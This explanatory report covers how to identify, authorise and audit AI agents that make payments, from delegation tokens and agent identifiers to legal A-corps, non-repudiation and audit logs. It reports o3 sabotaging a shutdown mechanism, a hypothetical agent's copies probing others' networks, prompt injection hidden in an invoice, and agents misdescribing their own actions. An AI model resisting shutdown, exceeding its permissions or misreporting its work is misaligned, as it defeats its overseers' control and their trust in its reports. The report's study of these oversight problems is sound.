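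| Actor profile, by McGuinness | Labels for types of actor, and common rules | Individual draft, version 00 (April 2026); due to expire on 1 November unless renewed |
| Verifiable actor chains, by Krishnan and colleagues | Rules for preserving and checking a chain | Individual draft, version 01 (June 2026); due to expire on 17 December unless renewed |

The working group's current charter includes delegation to automated agents, across several organisations if necessary, so some version of these ideas will probably become a standard, though it may take a while. Pieter Kasselman, a co-author of the transaction token draft, told the June meeting that some changes could help existing systems soon, but others would mean replacing infrastructure over nearly a decade.

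### An agent on a schedule

Delegation tokens work best when a person has just made a request. If the invoice agent runs by itself at 02:14 every night, the company has to decide whose name to put in the token's "sub" field.

The straightforward choice is for the agent to use its own credential. Jones and colleagues point out that a party acting on its own behalf is neither delegating nor impersonating, so the token would have "invoice-agent" as its subject and no "act" claim. The log would correctly contain no person's name.

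But OAuth can also make a scheduled run look like a request from Ana. When she first approves the agent, the server can issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent uses to get new tokens while she is away. A payment made weeks later, while Ana is asleep, could then be logged as "ana via invoice-agent". Her permission may be valid, but a reader could easily take the log line to mean that she asked for that payment.

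Transaction tokens allow the same mistake. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid using refresh tokens to obtain them, but let a program start a scheduled transaction for a user it has picked from information available to it. The program can name the user in a statement it signs itself, or even in an unsigned one. The token service must authenticate the program and check that it may make such a request, but the user doesn't have to supply anything in the exchange. The program might choose Ana only because she set up the schedule a year ago.

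Raut's April version solves this better by letting an agent acting independently leave out the field for whoever started it. A missing field would have distinguished the two possibilities that the memo in the earlier calculation could not. This relies on the software around the agent to record accurately whether a person made a request, so the company should also keep the schedule's records.

### One agent and several people

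Suppose Ana and her colleague Carla share a chat with the agent. Ana asks it to pay an $8,000 invoice from supplier 3318. Carla adds that the company owes the supplier $40,000 from last year, and the agent sends one payment of $48,000. The token's "sub" claim holds only one identifier. If the agent uses Ana's token because she started the conversation, the log will attribute the $40,000 that Carla added to Ana.

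Naming Carla in a nested "act" claim would be wrong because it would mean she was acting on Ana's authority. Naming the whole team as the subject would be accurate, but it would bring back a shared identity on the human side of the record.

The agent could instead use Ana's token for an $8,000 payment and Carla's for a $40,000 one. This works if the agent can separate their requests, and it lets the payment service check each person's permissions. It doesn't work for a single action that grew out of a discussion, such as choosing a supplier. In that case, the company would do better to have one person confirm the final action and have the agent use that person's token. The main proposals above still assume a single subject.

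### A chain across three companies

Suppose the invoice agent at Ana's company passes the job to an agent at a bookkeeping firm, which then instructs a bank. Each company has its own authorisation server and list of users. A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules, so it can't be used outside the company that issued it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend identity chaining for requests that cross from one domain to another.

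Each time the chain passes from one company to another, the first company's server signs a statement about Ana, and the next company's server uses it to issue its own token. McGuinness describes a similar chain in which an agent books a business trip for a user called Alice. Alice remains the subject throughout, while the current actor changes from her agent to the travel company's booking tool.

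The bank receives a token from its own server, based on a statement from the bookkeeping firm, which relied on Ana's company. If the bookkeeping firm's server leaves the invoice agent out of the chain, the bank may have no way to notice. Ana may also have a different identifier at each company. The verified chains that Krishnan and colleagues propose would help with the missing agent, but some firms won't want to reveal their internal agents to a bank, which is presumably why half a dozen options exist. Whether the three companies can later prove to one another what happened depends on the records each keeps.

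### An older system that accepts only an API key

Many payment systems can't read a delegation token, but a company can put a gateway in front of them. The agent presents its token to the gateway, which checks it, logs "ana via invoice-agent" and sends the payment on with the old API key. The payment system still logs "svc-payments", but an investigator can match that entry to the gateway's.

Matching by time and amount is risky if the company sends many similar payments. It is safer for the gateway to write a transaction number into any free-text field the old system accepts, such as the memo.

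The gateway must also be the only holder of the key. If Ben still has a copy, he can bypass the gateway and make a payment with no matching line in the gateway's log. The company could then tell that somebody had used the key directly, which it can't learn from the original log. It still couldn't tell whether that was Ben, since a thief with the key would leave the same evidence.

### Permission and intention

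Even a perfect delegation token is evidence only of permission. Anyone with the authorisation server's public key can check that the server signed the token and that nobody has altered it since. If the token passes both checks and the server was working properly, the invoice agent had permission to create payments for Ana between 02:13:30 and 02:18:30.

The token doesn't prove that the agent made the call. A thief could have used it within those five minutes, unless it was tied to a secret that only the agent had. McGuinness's draft includes rules for tying tokens to secrets along a chain.

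The token also doesn't prove that Ana wanted this payment. The agent might have misread the number when she asked it to pay supplier 3381. An attacker might have hidden an instruction in the invoice. Or Ana might have asked for exactly this payment and been wrong about the supplier. The token and the log line would be the same in all three cases.

A transaction token limits the permission to one supplier and one amount, but those details usually come from the program that requests the token. If the agent supplies the wrong amount, the server may sign it. The server could catch the error by comparing the request with an approved purchase order, or by asking Ana to confirm the supplier and amount on her phone. If she read the message before tapping "allow", her confirmation would be much better evidence of what she intended than a general approval from weeks before.

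Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an audit has to connect a user's intent with the delegation, the authorisation and the action. Their paper is an early individual draft from May 2026, and Fletcher told the June meeting that auditing was still a gap. A company can already make part of this connection by storing the transaction number with the agent's prompt log. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services to log complete transaction tokens, because a thief could reuse them, but the transaction number is safe to keep. An investigator could then trace the payment to the message Ana typed and see whether she wrote 3318 or 3381.

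## Agent identifiers: what exactly is identified

A delegation token for the $48,000 payment would name "invoice-agent" in its "act" claim, but that name can stay the same while almost everything behind it changes. Suppose the company moves the agent to a newer AI model on Monday. On Tuesday Ben rewrites its system prompt, the standing instructions that define its job. On Wednesday the company starts a second copy to clear a backlog, and at 02:14 on Thursday one of the copies pays the wrong supplier. Every log line that week reads "invoice-agent". If someone checks last month's payments for the same mistake, they may be checking the work of a different agent.

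### What the name could refer to

*AI Identity* separates several things people call an agent's identity. The model is a set of trained weights, which stays the same until someone retrains it. The agent is a configured deployment, meaning a model together with its prompt, tools and credentials, all of which can change. A workload is one run of the program on one machine. An identifier could also refer to the software product, which a vendor may sell to hundreds of companies, or to a single task, such as paying one invoice.

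The table shows which of these names would survive four common changes.

| The name picks out | A second copy starts | The program restarts | A new model replaces the old one | Someone edits the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same | New | Same |
| Software product | Same | Same | Same, perhaps a new version | Same |
| Configured deployment | Same, if the settings match | Same | The company must decide | The company must decide |
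| Running instance | New | New | New, if it requires a restart | Same, if the program keeps running |
| Single task | New, unless the copies share the task | Same, if the task resumes | Same, if the task resumes | Same |

A sub-agent is an instance that another agent launched, so the fourth row applies to it. The company also has to decide whether it counts as part of the agent that launched it. A nested "act" claim lists the sub-agent separately, but if it inherits its parent's key, its actions are recorded as the parent's.

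No single row suits every purpose. The deployment is enough to find out who at the company is in charge of the agent. An investigator needs the running instance, and preferably the task, to open the right trace. If the fault lies in the model, the company and the vendor's other customers will want to know which of their agents use it. The sensible course is to use the deployment as the main identifier and log the model version, prompt version, instance and task number with it.

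The extra fields also matter for the earlier probability calculation, which relied on how often the agent wrote memos on other nights. If Tuesday's new prompt included an instruction to stop writing memos, that rate no longer applies and the 77% result for Ana is invalid. A log that recorded the prompt version would show that the prompt had changed.

A company can also decide what counts as the same agent without noticing. Case (2026) points out in *Operational Identity* that a record system has two rules for what counts as the same thing, one that its documents declare and one that its software applies. In Case's example, a version field increases with every edit to a text, so the software treats two wordings of a rule as different rules even though the declared policy counts them as one. Every record can be accurate, and no consistency check will find anything wrong.

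Case writes about records in general, but the problem also applies to agents. Suppose company policy treats the invoice agent as one agent for as long as it pays invoices, but the deployment tool issues a new identifier after each prompt edit. A search for the agent's past mistakes would go back only to the last edit. Case proposes an audit that compares how the policy and the software group records, and reports a fault wherever the software separates records that the policy puts together. The audit doesn't treat the reverse as a fault, so it wouldn't by itself catch svc-payments, where the software groups users whom any sensible policy would keep apart.

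### Counting agents for the law

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law needs to identify AI agents in two ways. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal, so that a court can hold the right person responsible. "Thick" identity divides AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent that misbehaved.

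In their main example, set in 2030, a householder lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude launches 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and sends a group of small Qwen models to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain an approval from "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. Even thin identity is hard to establish, since the unclaimed Claude may have been working for the householder, a network-mapping company or someone else.

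Many legal scholars would stop at thin identity. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues reply that the people who use agents often can't foresee or monitor what the agents do, so penalizing those people will prevent only some of the harm. They compare this to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's killing spree but couldn't punish the employee. The comparison works only if penalties can influence an AI agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already change course in response to costs and obstacles, and would respond the same way to a fine that made their goals harder to reach.

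A penalty also has to reach the right agent, which they illustrate with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, the penalty doesn't deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both, or one will take the blame while the other carries on. Whether to treat the twins as one agent or two therefore depends on what they want, which is very hard to observe in AI agents. Seventeen copies of Claude might share one goal or each have a different one. Two copies with different prompts, one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, might cooperate or compete.

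Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the machine held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again after a shutdown, resistance rose among the models that had already shown it. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is a lot to infer from one added sentence, since "never run again" may have had an effect regardless of any copies.

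### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. They propose this instead of trying to work out each agent's goals. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded.

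When an owner sets up an A-corp, an AI manager receives a private key that can commit the A-corp to anything the law allows. The manager can issue narrower tokens to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A national registry would hold the matching public keys, so a bank could check in a fraction of a second that a request came from the A-corp and fell within the token's limits. The bank wouldn't need to know how many agents were involved or how long they had existed.

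If an A-corp had made the $48,000 payment, an investigator would use the signature on the request to identify the token behind it. They would then trace the token through any earlier delegations to the master key, the key to the A-corp, and the A-corp's registry entry to its owner. The A-corp couldn't avoid liability by saying that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because every action under its credentials would legally be its own. By default the owner would risk only what they had put into the A-corp, though courts could hold the owner personally liable in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

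This trail ends at the owner, who may not be the person who asked for the payment. The invoice agent's owner would presumably be the company or someone acting for it, and svc-payments can already be traced to the company. The A-corp would help most when a stranger encounters an agent of unknown origin, as the Philadelphia police did. Inside the company, an investigator would still need a delegation token or a prompt log to connect the payment to Ana.

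Arbel and colleagues also expect the A-corp to produce thick identity by itself. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave a powerful key to an agent with different goals would risk losing everything, so it would share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. In the long run, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with coherent goals.

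This is a prediction from economic theory, and nobody has tried it. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour when the payoffs change. That supports the claim that models respond to incentives, but it falls well short of showing that groups of them would organise themselves into stable firms. The argument also seems weak for an ordinary invoice agent, which has little of its own to protect if the company pays for the agent's computing power whatever happens.

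Arbel and colleagues need agents only to behave as if they were pursuing goals, which is a fair answer to the objection that their proposal treats software as if it had desires and fears. A more serious worry is that an A-corp would give resources to an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough not to. They reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owns, though this helps only if the court acts before the harm is done. They also consider the danger that A-corps will gradually take control of much of the economy, and suggest taxes, licences and limits set by voters.

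The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. The A-corp's disclosure rules are partly a response to this concern, but they work only if people use A-corps. Arbel and colleagues accept that many people wouldn't do so voluntarily, so they would eventually require agents that take significant public actions to carry A-corp credentials, and businesses to check those credentials, much as banks must check their customers. They also expect registration costs to stop owners from creating a new A-corp for every agent. That seems optimistic, since people who want to hide their assets already pay to set up chains of shell companies.

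### Credentials for a running program

The technical proposals are less ambitious, and companies can already use some of them. One is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), the standard behind SPIRE. SPIRE gives each registered program a signed document that binds a cryptographic key to a name made up of the organisation's domain and a path, such as "finance/invoice-agent".

Two programs with such documents can set up an encrypted connection in which each proves its identity to the other. But a request often passes through a gateway, and the payment service then receives only the gateway's identity. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) addresses this with proof tokens that travel with the request. *AI Identity* explains that the agent must sign the details of each request, including its address and the time, with a private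 key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

The IETF draft AIMS (AI Identity Management System) combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth and adds credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner. In April 2026 it was an individual submission whose security section read "TODO Security". *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) now lists it as part of the WIMSE group's work. The payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, so the basic approach is practical.

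A workload credential keeps the same name after a restart because the new process matches the same registration. The name usually also stays the same after a prompt edit, or after a model upgrade if the model runs elsewhere, because SPIRE checks the program and not the model behind it. Copies of the agent share the name too, unless administrators register something that differs between them. In the example, the payment service would receive the name "finance/invoice-agent" all week.

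### Agent directories

An agent directory, a central list of a company's agents with their permissions and status, could supply information that the credential leaves out. It works much like the list of staff accounts. Microsoft's version is Entra Agent ID, part of the Entra service that many companies already use for staff logins. NIST reports that many vendors are building such registries, along with tools for credentials, delegation and policy. *AI Identity* cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 of them for every human identity, so companies probably need the help.

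A directory entry normally describes a configured deployment, so it is a natural place to record the model, the prompt version and the date of each change. It can also name an employee as the agent's owner. When the company retires the agent, the directory can send other systems a request to remove the agent's access. Booth and colleagues suggest using the System for Cross-domain Identity Management for this, an existing standard for creating, updating and deleting accounts across systems.

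The directory relies on a credential to establish that a request came from the agent it describes. If the invoice agent still uses the svc-payments key, even a well-maintained directory entry won't help identify which agent made the request logged at 02:14. The directory also covers only registered agents.

### Identifiers that work between strangers

Workload credentials and directories are designed for systems run by one organisation. A website visited by another company's agent can't look the agent up in that company's directory. To address this, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier that outsiders could use to look up information about it. Arbel and colleagues count this among the schemes that could provide thin identity but not thick identity.

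A decentralised identifier, or DID, doesn't need a central issuer. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and an identifier based on the public one. Anyone can look up the public key and check that a signature came from the holder of the private key. This shows only that the same keyholder has come back. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, therefore pairs DIDs with verifiable credentials, or signed statements about the holder. The company could sign one saying that a particular DID belongs to its invoice agent, and a bank could check both the agent's signature and the company's.

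*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that central issuers suit agents badly, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. This hardly applies within a company, where the employer is an obvious issuer. The argument is somewhat persuasive between companies, but even there a bank is unlikely to accept a payment instruction from a self-made identifier unless someone it trusts has vouched for the holder. Whoever vouches is in effect an issuer, although each bank can choose which issuers to trust.

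Some researchers want the identifier to cover the model as well. An earlier scheme by Huang and colleagues includes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the model does. Ramil and colleagues object that an outside issuer vouches for this hash and nothing checks it while the agent runs, so an operator could swap in another model. Their design combines a model fingerprint, a record of how the agent performs over time, a DID and a signed delegation from a responsible human. If the agent's performance stops matching its declared model, the system flags a possible swap.

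*AI Identity* rejects behaviour as a sign of identity because an agent's actions vary from run to run. That objection holds for a single payment, which reveals little about which model made it, but results over many test cases could well expose a replacement, especially a much weaker one. A careful attacker who changed only how the agent treats supplier 3318 would probably still go undetected.

A model fingerprint also changes with every model upgrade, so Monday's new model would make the invoice agent a new agent. A company that rents its model over the internet never has the weights, so it can't compute the fingerprint and has to trust the one the developer reports.

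| Proposal | Who issues it | How long it lasts | How to revoke it | Link to a responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload credential (SPIFFE, WIMSE) | The organisation's identity server | Briefly, with automatic renewal | Delete the registration and let the credential expire | None in the basic credential; AIMS adds the owner |
| Agent directory entry | The organisation | Until an administrator removes it | Disable the entry and the agent's accounts | Named owner, if the company keeps it current |
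| DID with verifiable credentials | The holder creates the DID; others issue the credentials | The DID lasts as long as the key; credentials can expire | The issuer marks a credential as revoked | Only if a credential names the person |
| A-corp | A public registry; the AI manager issues tokens | Until the A-corp dissolves; tokens can expire sooner | The manager cancels a token | Registered owner |

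Short-lived credentials are good for security but create work for an investigator. By the time anyone asks about the 02:14 payment, the credential will have expired and the process may be gone, so the company needs to keep a record of which process received which credential. An issuer can revoke a misbehaving agent's credential, but if the agent is identified by a DID, the operator can create a new DID in moments and start again with no history. A separate problem is how much an identifier should reveal about the person behind it, since a lasting link to a named person reduces that person's privacy.

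A workload credential and a directory entry would meet most of the example company's need to identify its own agents. DIDs and A-corps are attempts to solve the harder problem of identifying agents that come from outside the company.

### NIST's project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) put many of these questions to industry in February 2026. Booth and colleagues asked what information is essential to an agent's identity, and whether it should be fixed or change with the task. They also asked whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve its actions.

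The project's list of standards to try includes SPIFFE and OAuth but not DIDs, which makes sense because the project concentrates on agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. If it succeeds, it would therefore help the company with the svc-payments account long before it helped the Philadelphia police.

Comments closed on April 2. The NCCoE has since published a summary of them on an online resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February paper used "AI". In mid-November the NCCoE was still asking on the page whether a demonstration was the right way to proceed. It aims eventually to publish a practice guide with working examples from its laboratories. So far it has published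 shorter pieces, most recently Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

The US government has the same problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that, according to the official Doug Cossa, federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

### What a key proves

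All of these systems check that the caller holds a private key or a token signed with one. *AI Identity* describes current methods as authenticating the "container" of identity and not its content. The payment service can verify that a request came from a program with the invoice agent's key, but not that the model is the one the company approved, that the prompt is intact, or that the next payment will be sensible.

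A new key can also end up being shared. Ben might copy the invoice agent's key into a test script that needs access by Friday, and the log would then show both as "invoice-agent". Short-lived credentials make this harder, but Ben could run the script under the agent's registration and let SPIRE issue it a valid credential. A company can keep the key inside a security chip that never releases it, but the chip will still sign whatever the software on that machine sends it. If the script and the agent can both reach the chip, they still share an identity.

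## Non-repudiation: evidence that an action cannot credibly be denied

Suppose a company has set up its keys so that only its invoice agent can sign requests as the invoice agent. A $48,000 payment still goes to the wrong supplier at 02:14, and the log entry reads "ana via invoice-agent". Ana says she never asked for the payment. The company now wants non-repudiation, or evidence strong enough to defeat her denial. A valid digital signature on the request provides only part of that evidence, because it ties the request to the agent but doesn't show that Ana asked for the payment.

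AU-10 is the non-repudiation control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The current wording, which Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation* reproduces, requires an organisation to "provide irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on behalf of an individual, performed actions the organisation has chosen to cover. NIST's examples include sending an email, signing a contract and approving a procurement request. An older wording, which survives in Cloudaware's *AU-10 NON-REPUDIATION*, required only protection against someone "falsely denying" an action. The older version seems better, since hardly any evidence is irrefutable and "falsely" leaves room for a denial that is true. Both versions treat a person and that person's software alike, so proof that the invoice agent made the payment for Ana would satisfy AU-10 whether or not Ana knew about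 it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 13888-1 (2020) has a more limited aim. It describes services that generate, store and verify evidence about a claimed event, so that people can resolve a dispute about whether it happened. According to a note to its definition of evidence, evidence can contribute to a proof but doesn't necessarily prove that something is true. The standard leaves dispute resolution to others. It also distinguishes several kinds of false denial. For example, a sender might deny having written and sent a message, and a recipient might deny having received it or taken notice of its content.

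### The lawyer's meaning and the engineer's

McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, argued that engineers had given "non-repudiation" a meaning the law doesn't recognise. In common law countries, people can always repudiate a signature attributed to them. They can say it is a forgery, or admit it is genuine but plead that the other side got it by fraud or undue influence. The law also has rules on mistake and duress. If they allege forgery, the party relying on the signature has to prove it is genuine. The traditional safeguard is a witness who watches the signing.

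The engineering definitions that McCullagh and Caelli quote go much further. One describes an authentication that nobody can later refute. McCullagh and Caelli object that this either moves the burden of proof to the alleged signer or abolishes the right to deny a signature. Checking a digital signature shows that somebody used a particular private key. The check takes place after the signing and, unlike a witness, does not show who was at the keyboard. They are especially critical of the "nonrepudiation bit", a single yes-or-no setting in a digital certificate. Twelve years later, *the myth of non repudiation* (2012), in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, made the same complaint and attributed the ambitious use of the term to some engineers and to the marketing staff of e-signature vendors.

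The burden of proof matters because often neither side can prove its case. If a malicious program on Ana's laptop used her key and then deleted itself, neither she nor the company can prove whether the program existed, so whoever has the burden loses. McCullagh and Caelli read Article 13 of a United Nations model law on electronic commerce as putting the burden on the signer, and note that Australia rejected that approach in its 1999 legislation.

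They proposed requiring people to sign on trusted computers that independent evaluators have checked against a detailed specification. The relying party could then fairly bear the burden, as with paper. This was a hard standard for home computers to meet in 2000. The solution applies only partly to agents, because although evaluators can check that a signing device does what its specification requires and nothing else, nobody can list in advance every payment an invoice agent ought to make.

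### Four premises

An argument from the signed payment request to Ana's responsibility needs four premises:

1. The signature is valid, so the request came from someone or something that could use the key, and nobody has altered it since.
2. Only one party could use the key.
3. Nobody had subverted that party's software.
4. The person it was acting for intended this payment.

Cryptography directly supports only the claim that the signature is valid. ISO/IEC defines an entity's private key as one that "can only be used by that entity", so sole control is part of the definition. If Ben has a copy, the key no longer fits that definition, but its signatures still verify.

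Some made-up numbers show where the weakness lies. Say the company is 99.99% sure of the signature. Given a valid signature, it is 98% sure that nobody else could use the key. Given both, it is 97% sure of the software, and given all of that, 80% sure that Ana intended the payment. The probability that every premise holds is:

`0.9999 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.80 ≈ 0.76`

A perfect signature scheme would leave the result at 76%. If the company raised its confidence in Ana's intention from 80% to 95%, the result would rise to 90%.

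The original svc-payments account can't provide non-repudiation, even leaving intention aside, because its API key doesn't produce a signature. The caller sends the key itself to the payment service, so the service could in principle have made up the request. If the company switched to a proper signing key but still let the script, the agent and Ben share it, every request would have a valid signature. But Ben could credibly say that the agent made the payment, and whoever runs the agent could credibly say that Ben did, so the signature would be nearly worthless as evidence against anyone inside the company. It could still be decent evidence against the company itself, which would have more trouble denying the payment to its bank because every known user of the key belongs to the company.

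ISO/IEC's standard addresses a version of this problem that arises when a scheme uses a secret key several parties could hold, so that any of them could have produced the evidence. The standard has a trusted third party create and check the evidence with a key that only the third party knows.

Giving the agent its own key fixes the premise about control of the key, but the premise about software needs separate support. People have accepted that premise too easily before. Britain's Post Office prosecuted branch managers using records from its faulty Horizon accounting system. Prompt injection makes the premise harder to support for agents. If the agent pays supplier 3318 because of a sentence hidden in an invoice, the program, the key and the model may all be exactly as the company installed them. A malware scan would find nothing, even though an outsider chose the payment.

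The signature also doesn't establish what Ana intended, because it is the agent's. A handwritten signature is at least some evidence that the signer saw the document, but Ana may never have seen the agent's request. A delegation token doesn't establish her intention either, since it is evidence only of permission.

### Asking a person to approve

The obvious fix is to have Ana sign too, by adding a signature to the phone confirmation described earlier. When she taps "approve", her phone signs the supplier's name and the amount with a key that never leaves the phone.

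The payment service has to compose the message from the actual request. If the agent composes it, Ana might approve a "routine supplier payment" without knowing it is for $48,000. Her signature also has to cover the exact supplier and amount, or someone could attach her approval to a different payment.

ISO/IEC distinguishes receiving a message from taking notice of its content, and the distinction matters even for a well-designed approval. The phone can record that it displayed the message and that someone tapped the button, but it cannot record that Ana took notice of the content, which is what the company wants to establish.

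NIST thinks heavy reliance on approvals can defeat their purpose. It compares the problem to an attack on login systems, in which a thief with a stolen password keeps sending login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop. Users develop the same habit when an agent keeps asking for access, even with no attacker involved. Once people approve requests by reflex, NIST argues, the approvals undermine the non-repudiation they were supposed to provide. NIST offers no measurements of how soon this happens with agents. In the invented case, the agent makes 300 calls for Ana in the hour around 02:14, so if each one needed her approval, she would have to make a decision every 12 seconds on average.

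Ana's approval is weaker evidence that she intended a payment if she often approves payments she doesn't want. Before looking at the approval, the company is 80% sure that she intended the payment, or odds of 4 to 1. If she approves 99% of the payments she wants and 90% of the ones she doesn't, her approval multiplies those odds by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, and the company's confidence rises only to about 81%. If she reads carefully and approves only 20% of unwanted payments, the odds rise almost fivefold and the confidence reaches 95%. The signed approval in the log looks the same in both cases. A company could estimate how often Ana approves unwanted payments by occasionally sending her a false request, much as many firms test their staff with fake phishing emails.

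Asking less often helps, so the company could require approval only for payments above $10,000 or to suppliers whose bank details have recently changed. NIST mentions another approach, in which the user approves a "flight plan" of the agent's actions in advance. This reduces interruptions but ties the approval less closely to a particular payment. If the plan was "pay this month's invoices", Ana could approve it in good faith and still truthfully deny that she meant to send $48,000 to supplier 3318.

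NIST also warns about agents asking users for information. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more input. If the agent asks Ana for her password this way, it can then log in as her, and the record will again name a person who may not have acted. The protocol's own guidance advises against using this feature for sensitive information.

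### Records from outside the agent

An approval produces good evidence about a single moment. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft revised in September, describes a way to connect such evidence to everything else that happened. The draft assumes that the agent is not trustworthy, because its behaviour is under investigation.

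An agent's own trace is useful for finding faults, but it is much weaker evidence for an outsider, because whoever controls the agent may be able to edit the trace, and the agent could omit or misdescribe an action. Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that an agent recording its own actions cannot alone "deliver non-repudiation to a third party." They want the user's software, the agent and the outside service each to produce records, which go to an auditing service separate from all three.

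The draft proposes four types of record. An interaction record contains what passed between the user and the agent, such as prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. An action record describes a call to a tool or service at the point where it took effect. A delegation record describes the authority one party gave another and any limits on that authority. An authorisation transition record describes a change in what a party may do, such as a new permission, a narrower one or an expiry. An auditor can read the transition records in sequence to work out what the agent had permission to do at any moment.

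Every record has a trace number for the whole job and a reference to the event that led to it. An action record for the 02:14 payment, adapted from the sample in the draft, might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-001",
  "trace_id": "pay-0214",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "payment-subagent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ana" },
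  "action": {
    "target": "payment-service",
    "operation": "create_payment",
    "supplier": "3318",
    "amount": "48000.00 USD"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "invoice-agent", "payment-subagent"]
}
```

The sample action in the draft has only a type, a target and an operation, so the company would have to add the supplier and the amount. The draft is also inconsistent about who writes this record. In its overview, the agent generates action records and the service generates separate "service records". The list of four record types then leaves out service records, and later sections describe an action record that captures the call at the service's boundary. The second version is better, because if the agent writes the action record, the company has to rely on the agent's description of its own payment.

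### Attestation and transparency logs

Independent records still need protection, and the draft combines two methods that prove different things.

Attestation is evidence about the machine that produced a record. In a typical design, a security chip stores a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine loads it, then signs the list of fingerprints. A separate verifier compares the list with the expected fingerprints. If they match, the company has good evidence of which program was running at 02:14 and of its configuration. This supports the premise that nobody had subverted the software. Attestation can also be much weaker, since the draft lets an agent or service simply sign a statement about itself.

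Vendors and foundations are working on the stronger kind of evidence. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* on an open standard that relies on hardware attestation for evidence about running agents.

Attestation has gaps that matter for the invoice agent. If the company rents its model over the internet, a chip in the company's own server can measure the harness but not the model. A malicious sentence in an invoice is data, not software, so the fingerprints would match even if an attacker had used that sentence to redirect the payment.

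A transparency log proves that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. The log only adds entries, and it issues a receipt for each one. Many such logs use a hash tree. The log computes a short fingerprint of every record, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing one digit in an old record would change that final fingerprint. A record's receipt holds the intermediate fingerprints anyone would need to recompute the final one from that record, about 20 in a log of a million records. Auditors can compare final fingerprints to check that the log hasn't shown them different histories.

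The log doesn't check whether a record is true. If the agent submits a false description of the payment at 02:15, the log will preserve it. The log also can't protect a record before it is registered, so someone could alter the record during any delay. Kühlewind and Birkholz want systems to register important records before they leave the place where they originated, or as soon as the network allows.

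Prompts contain confidential material, so the draft requires later specifications to allow a log entry that holds only a fingerprint of a conversation, while the company keeps the text. It has to do so for as long as a dispute might arise. If it deletes Ana's message after 30 days, the fingerprint will still prove that a message existed but will barely help anyone find out what she asked for.

### The $48,000 payment again

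Suppose the company had all of this in place, and the investigator searches for trace number pay-0214:

| Time | Record | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:13:00 | Interaction | Chat system | Ana: "Pay what we owe supplier 3381" |
| 02:13:30 | Authorisation transition | Authorisation server | The invoice agent may create payments for Ana until 02:18:30 |
| 02:13:50 | Delegation | Invoice agent | The payment sub-agent may pay supplier 3318 |
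| 02:14:05 | Action | Payment service | The sub-agent pays $48,000 to supplier 3318 |

Ana asked for a payment to supplier 3381, but the invoice agent passed the job on with a different number. The error therefore arose in the invoice agent, and the sub-agent followed the instructions it received. The delegation record comes from the agent under suspicion, but the investigator can check it against the authorisation server, which issued the sub-agent's token. Attestation would make it less likely that someone had replaced the agent's program that night. If a manager later changed Ana's message to "3318" to blame her, the message would no longer match its fingerprint in the transparency log.

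The records would look different if one of the other explanations were true. If Ben had made the payment, the action record would name a human actor. If a schedule had triggered the run, there would be no message from Ana, and the trail would start with the schedule. A missing message is not conclusive, though, because the chat system could have failed to record it.

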